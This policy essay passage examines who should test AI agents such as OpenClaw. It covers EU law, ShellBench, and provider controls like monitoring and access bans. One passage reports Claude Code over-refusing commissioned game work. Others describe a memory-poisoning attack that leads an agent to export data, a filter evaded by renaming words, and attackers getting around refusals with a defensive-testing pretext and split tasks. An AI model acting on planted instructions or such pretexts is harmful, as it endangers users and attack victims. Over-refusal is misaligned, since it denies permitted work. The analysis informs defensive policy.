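| Outsider who significantly modifies a model | A company that does very extensive retraining | The same, but only for the modification | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A firm selling an agent that screens job applicants | Show that the finished system meets the Act's requirements before selling it | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
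| Business that uses a high-risk system | An employer that buys that agent | Follow the instructions and supervise the system | The same dates |
| Provider of any other system | Most makers of personal assistants | No general duty to test | – |

An outsider who retrains a model rarely becomes its provider. The change has to significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the computing power used for the original training. Even above that threshold, the outsider is responsible only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

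The one-third threshold is more than 33 times the typical cost of fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues found. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a short fine-tune that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests would probably fall far below the threshold.

Adding a scaffold takes no training, so it doesn't normally make anyone a model provider. But if the developer has excluded its model from the EU market, whoever builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU counts as the model's provider, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

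The person who adds the scaffold may still be the provider of a system, and their duties depend on what the system is for. Suppose a firm sells a general office agent and a customer sets it up to rank job applicants. The Act treats this use as high-risk, so the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the current text of the law, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the firm that sold the agent must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer access for testing.

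This is the closest the Act comes to making several parties test a combination together, and the exceptions are large. The original firm doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the product's terms might be enough. People who publish free, open-source tools don't have to make the written agreements on information and assistance that the Act requires of other suppliers, so if an agent's email tool came from GitHub, its author probably doesn't have to help the customer.

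None of this applies yet. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared in June, the Commission's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on who is responsible for what. Most agents will never be high-risk. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, and these probably include an agent that sorts one person's email.

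For outside scaffolds in general, the more relevant duty falls on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. When they manage a model's risks, they must consider its autonomous abilities and its use in agents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and its appendix on evaluation calls for testing with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those developers expect people to use. If OpenClaw already supports a model, the model's developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect people to run it there. But the developer still has to predict typical use, and doesn't have to test any particular customer's agent.

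The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026, and it can demand access to the models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Regulators know how to find those two companies, but they don't know how to find everyone who has installed OpenClaw.

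In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also places its duties on companies that train the largest models. Liability for a finished agent depends more on contracts and ordinary law, which courts apply after the damage. xAI's Grok Bot, for instance, has been able to phone people on a user's behalf since November 2026. Its terms of use make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible, according to Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*. Such terms can divide liability between xAI and its customer, but the person called never agreed to them.

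### Official advice on OpenClaw

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) expects whoever runs an agent to test it. In May 2026 it published a guide to OpenClaw, IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), which draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It recommends that users decide in advance what counts as a pass, and then try some specific tests:

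- Ask the agent to use an application or open a file that it shouldn't be able to reach, and check that it fails. A setting elsewhere on the system can leave a restriction switched on but not working.
- Ask it to "clean up the folder". It should pause, show what it intends to delete and wait for approval. Users should also refuse the approval and see what the agent does next.
- Plant hostile instructions in material the agent will read, especially if it uses skills from strangers.

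These are good tests because they check the whole installation and users can run them without access to the model's parameters, but they will still miss some problems. IMDA describes an attack that plants two notes in the agent's memory at different times. One is an instruction to gather all the relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks reasonable, and nothing goes wrong until the agent next writes a report. Tests run before either note was planted would not detect the attack.

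IMDA also advises against using the standard version of OpenClaw for anything critical, which for individuals includes financial transactions. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws connected with the program, over 10 of them critical. IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, but wants people to accept the risk deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting. This is sensible, but it is only advice, and people who overlook default settings are especially unlikely to read an eleven-page government document.

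In March 2026, China issued its own OpenClaw security guidance for cloud providers and developers as well as users, which IMDA lists among its references. In Britain, the heads of four regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents on 16 November. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports that they think existing law already applies and expect firms to meet their obligations before launch. That puts the burden on companies that sell finished agents, but a person who assembles one at home isn't launching a product.

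### What the OpenClaw Foundation tests

Most of the Foundation's testing covers the program. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the project tests each release's installation and upgrades on several operating systems, its live chat channels and its performance. A public scorecard grades 50 parts of the program across 280 areas. The project also has mathematical models of its riskiest permission rules, but according to the documentation, these check the design and don't prove the code correct. Users can run a security audit of their own installation, which comes closer to testing a finished agent. But the audit checks settings, and can't show what a particular model will do with its permissions.

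In November 2026 the Foundation and several partners published ShellBench, which does test models and scaffolds together. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or planning a day, from patterns in more than 10 million real requests. The agent typically has to work through about 188 files, some of them out of date and some containing phishing emails. It passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. The first version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, according to Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. The December version covers 19 models in five scaffolds, with one pair left out. Each combination made nine attempts at each task:

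(19 × 5 − 1) × 100 × 9 = 84,600 attempts

The agents passed 42.9% of the time and failed at least one safety requirement 17.1% of the time. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% still failed on safety, so a user who checked only for correctness would have missed those failures.

Many of these failures are milder than they sound. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a requirement that the plan account for a school pickup. Koc and colleagues point out that an answer can fail such a requirement by leaving something out, and they don't rate how much harm a failure would do. The marking is also uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the test, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, they agreed with 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures, so many recorded failures may be false alarms. But the judge passed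 far more safety requirements than it failed, so even an error rate of three in 84 among the passes could mean thousands of missed failures. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than 17.1%.

The results also bear on how much testing is enough. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and passed all three attempts in 48.8% of the groups of three. If it had just passed a task, the chance that it would also pass the next two attempts was

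0.488 / 0.625 ≈ 78%

If someone tries a task once, sees it work and sets it to run on a timer, the agent will fail at least once in the next two runs about 22% of the time. Some of this inconsistency may come from the judge.

Across all the models, the choice of scaffold mattered much less than the choice of model, with a typical spread of 8 points between scaffolds and 48 between models. Among the five best models, the spread was 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 between models. Someone choosing between leading models might therefore gain as much by trying another scaffold, though Koc and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from five models picked for their scores.

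The Foundation compared its own product, OpenClaw, with its competitors', but OpenClaw came third of the five, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A more practical complaint is that the archived records reproduce the published pass rates for only 79 of the 94 combinations. Reproducing the other 15 requires a final list of accepted runs, which the researchers have not supplied.

### Who is best placed to do it?

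The main argument for having developers test agents is efficiency. So many agents run on so few models that fixing a fault in one model can improve thousands of agents at once. Developers should test their models in the most popular outside scaffolds, as the EU code already implies, but a developer such as Anthropic can't test an invoice agent it doesn't know about.

The person or business that assembles the agent knows exactly which tools it has and can quickly remove a permission. The computing cost is modest. Koc and colleagues estimate that one attempt costs $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra, so running 100 tasks three times each would cost about $57 or $330. Writing good tasks is more expensive. Four people besides the author reviewed each ShellBench task, and few small companies could do the same. They would also have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever they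 added a skill or the provider changed the model.

A shared testing body could write one set of tasks for everybody, but it couldn't test everybody's agent. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, and combining each of ShellBench's 94 pairs with each of the 19,388 tool servers in Stein's collection, one server at a time, gives about 1.8 million agents.

Whoever assembles the agent therefore has to run the final test, because it must happen where the agent is. It is reasonable to require this of businesses, provided that developers disclose known failures and a shared body supplies the tasks. A requirement would have little effect on hobbyists, because nobody would know whether they had complied. The scaffold's author could reach them by building tests into the program, and for many home users those may be the only tests ever run. OpenClaw could, for instance, run IMDA's folder test automatically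 before it lets an agent delete files unattended.

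## What can the provider of a closed model do about outside agents?

If a small company runs its invoice agent on Claude, each step the agent takes begins with a request to the provider's servers. The provider may not know what the agent is for, but it can refuse the request, raise the price, replace the model or close the account. Since most agents run on three families of models, one such decision can affect thousands of products.

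### What the provider sees

The scaffold sends its tool list and the conversation with each request, so the provider can see that the model has an email tool and has asked to write to a particular customer. The provider can't see the tool run, only the result the scaffold reports, such as "sent". If the tool also copied the message to a stranger, the next request might not show it.

Business customers often want to run agents on systems they control. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* introduced a private test in which the company's ready-made agents run in a customer's own cloud or on the customer's premises.

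The table lists the main levers that a provider has.

| Lever | What it can stop | What the provider can't see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Uses by businesses that want to keep to their contracts | Breaches that leave no trace in the requests |
| Identity checks | A banned customer who returns under the same name | Who else uses a verified customer's account |
| Price and rate limits | Constant, heavy use | Whether one cheap request does serious harm |
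| Recognising the calling software | Scaffolds that identify themselves honestly | Scaffolds that imitate an approved one |
| Reading tool definitions and calls | Openly dangerous requests | What the tool does on the user's machine |
| Automatic monitoring | Patterns of misuse across many requests | Steps sent to another provider, or text the provider has agreed not to keep |
| Training the model to refuse | Harmful requests that the model recognises | Facts that the scaffold leaves out or invents |
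| Tiered access | Strangers' use of the most dangerous abilities | What approved customers connect the model to |
| Suspension | Further use through that account | Damage already done, and the same agent running on another model |
| Retiring a model | Further use of a faulty version on the provider's servers | How existing agents behave with the replacement |

Automatic monitoring is hard because most customers are innocent. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 100 of them misuse agents. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. About 92% of the flagged accounts would be innocent, so the provider needs people to check the flags before it bans anyone, and the misuse can continue during the checks.

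When a provider replaces a model, an agent can switch to the new one without its owner deciding anything, if the owner chose a short name rather than an exact version. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the project's guide to connecting Claude, the short name "haiku" now selects Claude Haiku 5.5. An agent set to an exact older version keeps using it. If the provider retires that version to remove a fault, the owner has to choose a new model, and any tests of the agent with the old one lose much of their value.

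### The dispute over subscriptions

The best-documented use of these levers in 2026 concerned money. A programmer can pay for Claude through the API, which charges per token, or through a subscription with a flat monthly price and usage limits. When a subscriber logs in, the software receives a digital pass that lets it use the account, and outside scaffolds could use that pass too. A Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of Claude at API prices, when the most expensive subscription cost $200.

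In January, Anthropic blocked outside programs that were posing as Claude Code. One was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that labelled its requests to look like Claude Code's. The main reason Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar gave was that outside scaffolds caused faults the company couldn't diagnose. The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

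Google acted next. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blogger's timeline, dates Google's first restrictions to 12–14 February. They affected people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding product. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, blamed "malicious usage", but the harm he described was slower service for other customers, and he said Google had limited capacity. VentureBeat noted that Google did not present this as a security matter. Some users reported losing their entire Google accounts, though Google said it had cut off only Antigravity.

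PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that on 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. But it kept the rule and updated its guidance to name Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as tools that can't be used with an Antigravity login. People could still use Gemini in other coding agents with a paid API key.

According to the blogger's timeline, Anthropic published new terms between 17 and 20 February that allowed subscribers' passes to work only in Claude Code and on the Claude website. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts that Anthropic then said nothing was changing. In practice, OpenClaw's users could keep using their subscriptions for about six more weeks.

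At noon California time on 4 April, Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering outside scaffolds, starting with OpenClaw. A recipient posted the company's email about the change online (firloop, in *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*). Users could stay logged in and pay separately for "extra usage", and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, or a refund. It said it made the change because these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, also told users that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

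Neither the email nor Cherny's quoted statement mentions safety, and paid API access stayed open. A user running OpenClaw with full shell access and no sandbox could still use the same Claude model with the same permissions that afternoon by paying more for API access.

Some customers doubted that capacity was the whole reason. One commenter under the email pointed out that subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits, and that Claude Code's own scheduling features could use them up just as fast. Another replied that a flat price works only if most people use a fraction of their allowance, whereas an agent on a timer can use nearly all of it. That explains why Anthropic was losing money on such users. The first commenter has a point too, because a rule aimed only at reducing load would have treated heavy Claude Code users the same way. Anthropic evidently also wanted to reserve scarce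 computing power for its own products, as it more or less admits in the email.

The rule then changed repeatedly. OpenClaw can use Claude by sending requests with the subscriber's pass or by starting the official Claude Code program and giving it tasks. In April, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote that Cherny had publicly allowed the second method but that Anthropic's servers were still blocking parts of OpenClaw's instructions.

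In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents and for scripts that run Claude Code automatically. According to Zed, which makes a code editor, the credit was to start on 15 June and be worth $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Anthropic would charge usage against the credit at API prices, and any unspent credit would expire, so VentureBeat said the restored access came with a significant catch. Anthropic suspended the change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* told subscribers that outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

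That notice doesn't quite match what users found. In July, the blog Invidious Musings (2026) reported that Pi, another outside scaffold, still incurred per-token charges when it used a Claude login directly. As of late November, according to OpenClaw's guide, a subscription works through the official Claude Code program. The guide also describes how to send requests directly with a long-lived pass.

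Since 7 October some plans have also included credit for the ordinary API. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for individuals on Max plans and up to $500 for a team. The cheaper Pro plan includes none. If a customer has no other credit, the agent's requests stop when the allowance runs out, which is a fairly safe default for an owner who never thought about spending limits.

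OpenAI took the opposite course. After Anthropic's January block, OpenCode's creator said he was working with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions inside OpenCode. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that Sam Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex when Anthropic announced its credit in May. OpenAI's openness was as commercial as Anthropic's restrictions, since OpenAI already employed OpenClaw's creator and gained customers whenever a competitor turned them away.

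### Recognising an outside scaffold

A provider that wants to treat outside scaffolds differently first has to recognise them. It can look at the labels attached to a request or search the instructions for phrases that a particular scaffold uses. Both come from the user's side, so they are easy to change. Steinberger wrote that renaming a few words was enough to get OpenClaw's instructions past Anthropic's filter. He said he would not do this himself, though others did.

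The version check for newer models has a similar limit. When OpenClaw uses a subscriber's pass directly, it sends a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic uses to decide which models to offer. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, its reply includes an acceptable one, and OpenClaw then resends the request with that number. The check is reasonable for keeping software compatible, but it would do little to keep out anyone Anthropic considered dangerous.

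Stricter filters wrongly flag more customers. In the discussion where Steinberger posted, one customer said they had received the message about outside apps while running Claude Code itself on temporary virtual machines. The report is unverified, but Anthropic had acknowledged similar mistakes in January.

The distinction is even less useful now that OpenClaw can use Claude Code. Claude Code, the official program, makes the request, while OpenClaw supplies the task and keeps control of tool approvals. The provider could correctly identify Claude Code and still know little about who or what is directing it.

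*Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print) from a third-party developer tool an acceptable use?*, a question on Google's developer forum, shows the same problem from the customer's side. The writer wanted to start Google's official program from another program, without interfering with the login. Google's terms forbid using the service "in connection with products not provided by us", which could cover almost anything that launches it, even an ordinary code editor.

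### What did the cut-off achieve?

OpenClaw's users could respond to the April cut-off by paying more, changing models or giving up their agents. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many did each. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs would rise by up to 50 times for some people. Axios found users considering models they could run at home, and in May some of Anthropic's critics on X said they were moving to Codex. Those critics are not a representative sample of OpenClaw's users, and some may not have switched.

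The number of people affected is uncertain. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw around the time of the cut-off but gives no source.

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, can tell which program sent a request and which model answered. Its figures could therefore show changes in the models that OpenClaw's users choose, but they would be easy to misread because they leave out subscribers who deal directly with Anthropic, the people the cut-off affected. If 1,000 of those subscribers moved to OpenRouter and kept using Claude, the figures would show Claude use rising in OpenClaw, although nobody new had started using it. A better study would follow the same users from March to May and record both which models they choose and how many unattended runs they make.

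The cut-off did not stop OpenClaw. Version 2.0 came out less than five months later with changes to its memory, skills and automations, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

It may have reduced agents' autonomy a little. To save tokens, Steinberger changed OpenClaw's defaults so that the heartbeat timer was off when people used Claude through its command line. No safety rule had led to that change. Without the timer, an agent has fewer chances to do harm unobserved, though its owner could presumably turn the timer back on.

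Price is still a weak brake on an agent that runs all day. An agent that sends an 8,000-token prompt every half hour sends about 140 million tokens a year. At the API prices in OpenClaw's guide, the input alone would cost

140 × $4 = $560 with Claude Opus 5.5

140 × $0.10 = $14 with Claude Haiku 5.5

Someone who can't afford one model can keep the agent's timer and switch to a cheaper model, which might make the agent less safe. In ClawsBench, the clear results of the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were harmful more often than those of the larger models. This is only one small model from one company, so the pattern may not hold for others, but a provider that raises prices to discourage risky agents should check which models people use instead.

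### Using access for safety

Anthropic's two newest top models are a clearer case of restricting access for safety. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

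This arrangement works better for controlling outside agents than banning particular scaffolds. Anthropic doesn't need to know whether a request came from OpenClaw or a new program, because it controls which version of the model answers. Adding tools to Fable doesn't remove the safeguards that run on Anthropic's servers. Outsiders might still get around them, as the attacks on GPT-5.5 in science scaffolds showed, but Anthropic can then change the safeguards for everyone at once.

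A provider can also send a risky request to a weaker model. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines a request on cybersecurity grounds, Anthropic can pass it to the older Sonnet 5, and OpenClaw has opted into this for people who use API keys directly. An investigator with a harmless question may then get an answer, while someone planning an attack gets less capable help. The provider must first judge the request correctly, and it sees only the part the scaffold sends.

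An application for Mythos tells Anthropic who the customer is and what they intend to do, but it can't guarantee what their agent will do later. A hospital might have a good reason for wanting the model and then connect it to an inbox where a stranger can plant instructions. Anthropic could reasonably ask applicants which scaffold and tools they plan to use, but the answer would be out of date as soon as somebody installed a new skill.

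A provider can close the accounts of people who misuse its model, but only after the misuse has begun. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) describes how attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state built a system around Claude Code and tools connected through MCP. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims.

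The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and had split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. This got around the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Monitoring could still reveal the pattern because many of the jobs passed through one provider. The bans stopped the attackers from using those accounts, but they came too late for the organisations already broken into, and the attackers kept whatever they had built around the model.

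### Where banned users can go

OpenClaw's guide to Claude recommends subscription-style plans from OpenAI and three Chinese providers (Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai) as alternatives. An owner who switches keeps the agent's memory, tools and permissions and changes only the model, so a ban by one company can reduce the use of autonomous agents much less worldwide than on that company's servers.

Suppose a share s of all OpenClaw agents run on Claude, and a fraction q of their owners give up when Anthropic cuts them off. The total number of agents falls by

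reduction = s × q

If 40% of outside agents use Claude (s) and an access ban makes 10% of their owners give up (q), the total number of agents falls by 4%. But if the other owners all switch to models that resist attack less well, the overall risk could still rise. These figures are invented for illustration, and judging whether a ban had made outside agents safer would require the real values of both s and q.

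Claude is also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. This helps businesses that already keep their data there, but it puts another company between Anthropic and the customer. Someone Anthropic has banned might try to return through a cloud account, and the companies would probably have to share information to recognise them. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids companies that build Claude Code into their products from reselling Claude or paying for it on their users' behalf. Without such a rule, hundreds of people could share one reseller's account. Anthropic would see them as a single customer, and suspending the account over one person's misuse would cut off everyone.

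Programmers can also replace the model in an official scaffold. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some have run Claude Code on cheaper models, including OpenAI's. A good permission check in Claude Code itself may still benefit these users, but a safeguard on Anthropic's servers doesn't apply to requests sent elsewhere. If the replacement model has open weights, users can run it themselves without a provider.

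A ban works best when no other provider offers a comparable model. Mythos comes closer to meeting this condition in hacking than an ordinary model does in sorting email. Even for Mythos, a ban stays this effective only until open models catch up.

### Privacy, competition and research

A provider that reads an agent's requests is also reading its owner's work, which may include private email, medical records or a company's source code, even when the owner asked only for a summary. Anthropic offers some organisations "Zero Data Retention", under which it does not keep the text of their requests. This protects customers if somebody breaks into Anthropic, but it also makes an attack spread over ten days harder to recognise, because investigators can't go back to earlier requests. Providers could screen each request as it arrives and keep only a short record of the risk, but a part of an attack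 that looked harmless would leave little in that record.

Providers that sell their own agents also have a reason to restrict other people's. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues that Anthropic should sell access in the form programmers want instead of punishing its best customers (Tan, in *Anthropic's War on Its Own Power Users*). Tan has an interest in the matter, because investors in start-ups benefit from cheap access to models. But Anthropic's earlier conduct gives the worry some basis. In June 2025, it cut nearly all of the coding company Windsurf's direct supply of Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's current terms on logins allow enforcement without notice.

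Sudden action is much easier to justify against someone using an agent to break into companies than against a paying customer whose agent is expensive to serve. A provider could reduce suspicion by publishing separate rules for the two cases, with an immediate stop and a quick appeal for suspected danger, and a fixed notice period for changes in price or commercial terms. Regulators could then tell more easily whether a company had called a competitor unsafe for competitive reasons.

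Blunt refusals also block legitimate work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from programmers that a broad rule blocked work their clients had commissioned, with no exemption. A program can't easily distinguish a pirate from a contractor when both ask it to recreate the same game. The investigators at Hugging Face had the same difficulty when they asked closed models to analyse an attack.

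Independent safety tests also depend on access. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid automated use without an API key or special permission, so a researcher can't run thousands of automated tests on a personal subscription alone. The API stayed open, so the April cut-off did not prevent such tests. AutoRedClaw's results for Claude in OpenClaw appeared six months later.

Restrictions on competitors are more troublesome for research. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had been using Claude to compare models and test safety responses, and Anthropic said this broke its rules on competition. Anthropic had a legitimate interest in stopping a competitor from copying its product, but companies that test each other's models can find faults that each company's own testers miss. An exemption for safety testing would need a limit on what the tester could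 keep, since answers that reveal a fault can also help train another model.

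## What happened when earlier platforms let outsiders extend them?

Facebook, Apple, Google and Microsoft had to decide how much outsiders could do with their products long before people connected language models to email inboxes.

| Platform | What outsiders could add | What went wrong | How long the owner took | Control gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Apps that read data about users and their friends | One app collected data on at least 50 million friends for a political consultancy | 20 months from decision to general cut-off, with some exceptions until 2018 | Apps lost general access to friends' data | Existing apps had to change, and some lost data they relied on |
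| iPhone | Unofficial programs, then apps approved by Apple | Worms spread between unlocked phones | About a year from the first iPhone to the App Store | Apple reviews and signs each app | Some useful features arrived late |
| Chrome | Extensions that read and change web pages | Updates turned trusted extensions hostile | More than six years from proposal to full replacement | Extensions can't download extra code after review | Weaker ad blockers |
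| Windows | Security software deep in the system | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million devices | About a year from the failure to a preview of an alternative | Security companies can start moving their products out | Those companies have to rebuild their products |

### Facebook

When someone installed a Facebook app, its maker could also collect data about that person's friends, who had neither installed the app nor agreed to this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of data about friends, including birthdays, photos, work histories and political views. Friends could opt out, but the setting was on a page about apps, where people who didn't use apps had little reason to look. App makers ticked a box to accept Facebook's rules, and Facebook generally gave them access without screening them.

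Facebook settled these allegations for $5 billion without a trial, but many of them rest on the company's own documents. By August 2013 Facebook had decided to end access to friends' data. In an audit the next month, it found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 for each of its monthly users. An employee was surprised that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

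Facebook announced the change on 30 April 2014 and gave existing apps another year. After that year, it privately let more than two dozen companies keep their access, in a few cases until June 2018. Money influenced some of these decisions. In 2013, Facebook considered cutting off app makers that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking the bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data.

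The one-year grace period made existing apps more valuable. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had an app on Facebook. According to *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, this made him an appealing partner for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, because any new app would have had to follow the stricter rules. His company signed a contract with the consultancy's affiliate on 4 June 2014, five weeks after Facebook's announcement. About 250,000–270,000 people used the app, which collected data on 50–65 million of their friends, or roughly 185 to 260 friends per user.

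Facebook learned of the deal from the press in December 2015 and told both parties to delete the data. It didn't publicly acknowledge the matter until 16 March 2018, according to the SEC (2019), the US financial markets regulator. Kogan and the consultancy's affiliate both certified that they had deleted the data, but the FTC said in 2019 that someone still had the data or models built from it. The FTC later ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people to get the data, but the firm was bankrupt by then and did not contest the case.

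The UK data regulator fined Facebook £500,000 after finding that it had given app makers unfair access to personal data from 2007 to 2014 and had failed to make suitable checks on them. Dissent (2018) reproduces the finding in *ICO issues maximum £500,000 fine to Facebook*. Facebook paid the fine without admitting liability, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*.

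Facebook ran the interface on its own servers and could have switched it off at any time, just as the provider of a closed model can switch off access. It took 20 months to go from decision to cut-off more because of its commercial interests and its promises to app makers than because of any technical difficulty. A provider that gives existing agents a long grace period for a dangerous feature could create the same market in old accounts.

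### The iPhone

Apple started with much tighter control. The first iPhone, released in June 2007, ran only Apple's own programs, and Apple told outside programmers to write web pages for it instead. Within about two months, people had found ways to "jailbreak" the phone, which meant removing its restrictions so they could install unofficial programs. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008. Apple reviews each app and signs it digitally, and an ordinary iPhone won't run an app without an approved signature.

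People with unlocked phones still got some features first. They could record video and copy and paste text before Apple added both in June 2009. In 2010 Apple rejected an app that synced a phone with a computer over Wi-Fi. Its developer sold it to owners of unlocked phones, and Apple released its own wireless syncing the following year. Similarly, outsiders connected Claude to calendars months before Anthropic did.

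The unlocked phones were also easier to attack. In November 2009 a worm spread between phones whose owners had installed a remote-login program and kept its default password, changing the wallpaper to a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Another worm soon used the same weakness to target customers of a Dutch bank. Apple's review offered these people little protection because they had bypassed it.

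App review also lets Apple decide which apps may compete with its own. Since March 2024, European competition law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU.

### Chrome extensions

Google opened its Chrome browser to extensions around the start of 2010. Many extensions request permission to read and change data on every website. An ad blocker needs this permission to work, but a hostile extension can use it to read someone's email. Chrome also updates extensions automatically, so the code running a year later may differ from the code the user approved.

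Attackers have gained control of browser extensions in two ways. Some buy a popular extension. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users when its author sold it in 2020. Google disabled it in February 2021 because it contained malware. Others take over a publisher's account. In December 2024, they tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and used the company's account to publish a malicious update, which passed Google's review and stayed up for about a day.

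Google had proposed a stricter system, Manifest V3, in late 2018, but did not finish removing the old one until 2025. Under the new system, extensions can't download more code after Google has reviewed them. Most extensions that block web requests must also give Chrome a list of rules to apply, rather than inspect and block each request themselves. This exposes less of the user's browsing to extensions, but it weakened some ad blockers, whose developers were suspicious of the change because Google earns most of its money from advertising.

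The ban on downloaded code makes review more useful, because reviewers can see all the code an extension will run. It would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attackers, who included their code in the version they submitted. A similar ban would be harder to apply to an agent's skills, since a skill can include an instruction to read a web page whose owner can rewrite it at any time.

### Windows and CrowdStrike

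Makers of antivirus and similar software have often run part of it in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which has almost complete control of the computer. This helps the software catch attacks that try to hide from ordinary programs. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas an ordinary program usually crashes only itself.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, report that it affected 8.5 million devices. The percentage in the title understates the harm, because large organisations owned many of the machines. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage in the billions of dollars and lists governments and critical infrastructure among the victims.

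CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers had crashed and couldn't start normally to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. This is worrying for anyone who relies on correcting failures after release, because the company noticed the fault quickly, knew how to fix it and had a direct connection to its customers' machines.

According to MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024), Microsoft said that a 2009 understanding with the European Commission prevented it from moving outside software out of the kernel, as Apple had begun doing on the Mac in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* went further and said that Microsoft could not legally restrict access to the kernel.

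The Commission rejected this. A spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that Microsoft was "free to decide on its business model" and had not raised security concerns with the Commission before or after the failure. In September, the EU's top competition official also denied that competition law had made the outage worse (Crofts and Hirst, 2024).

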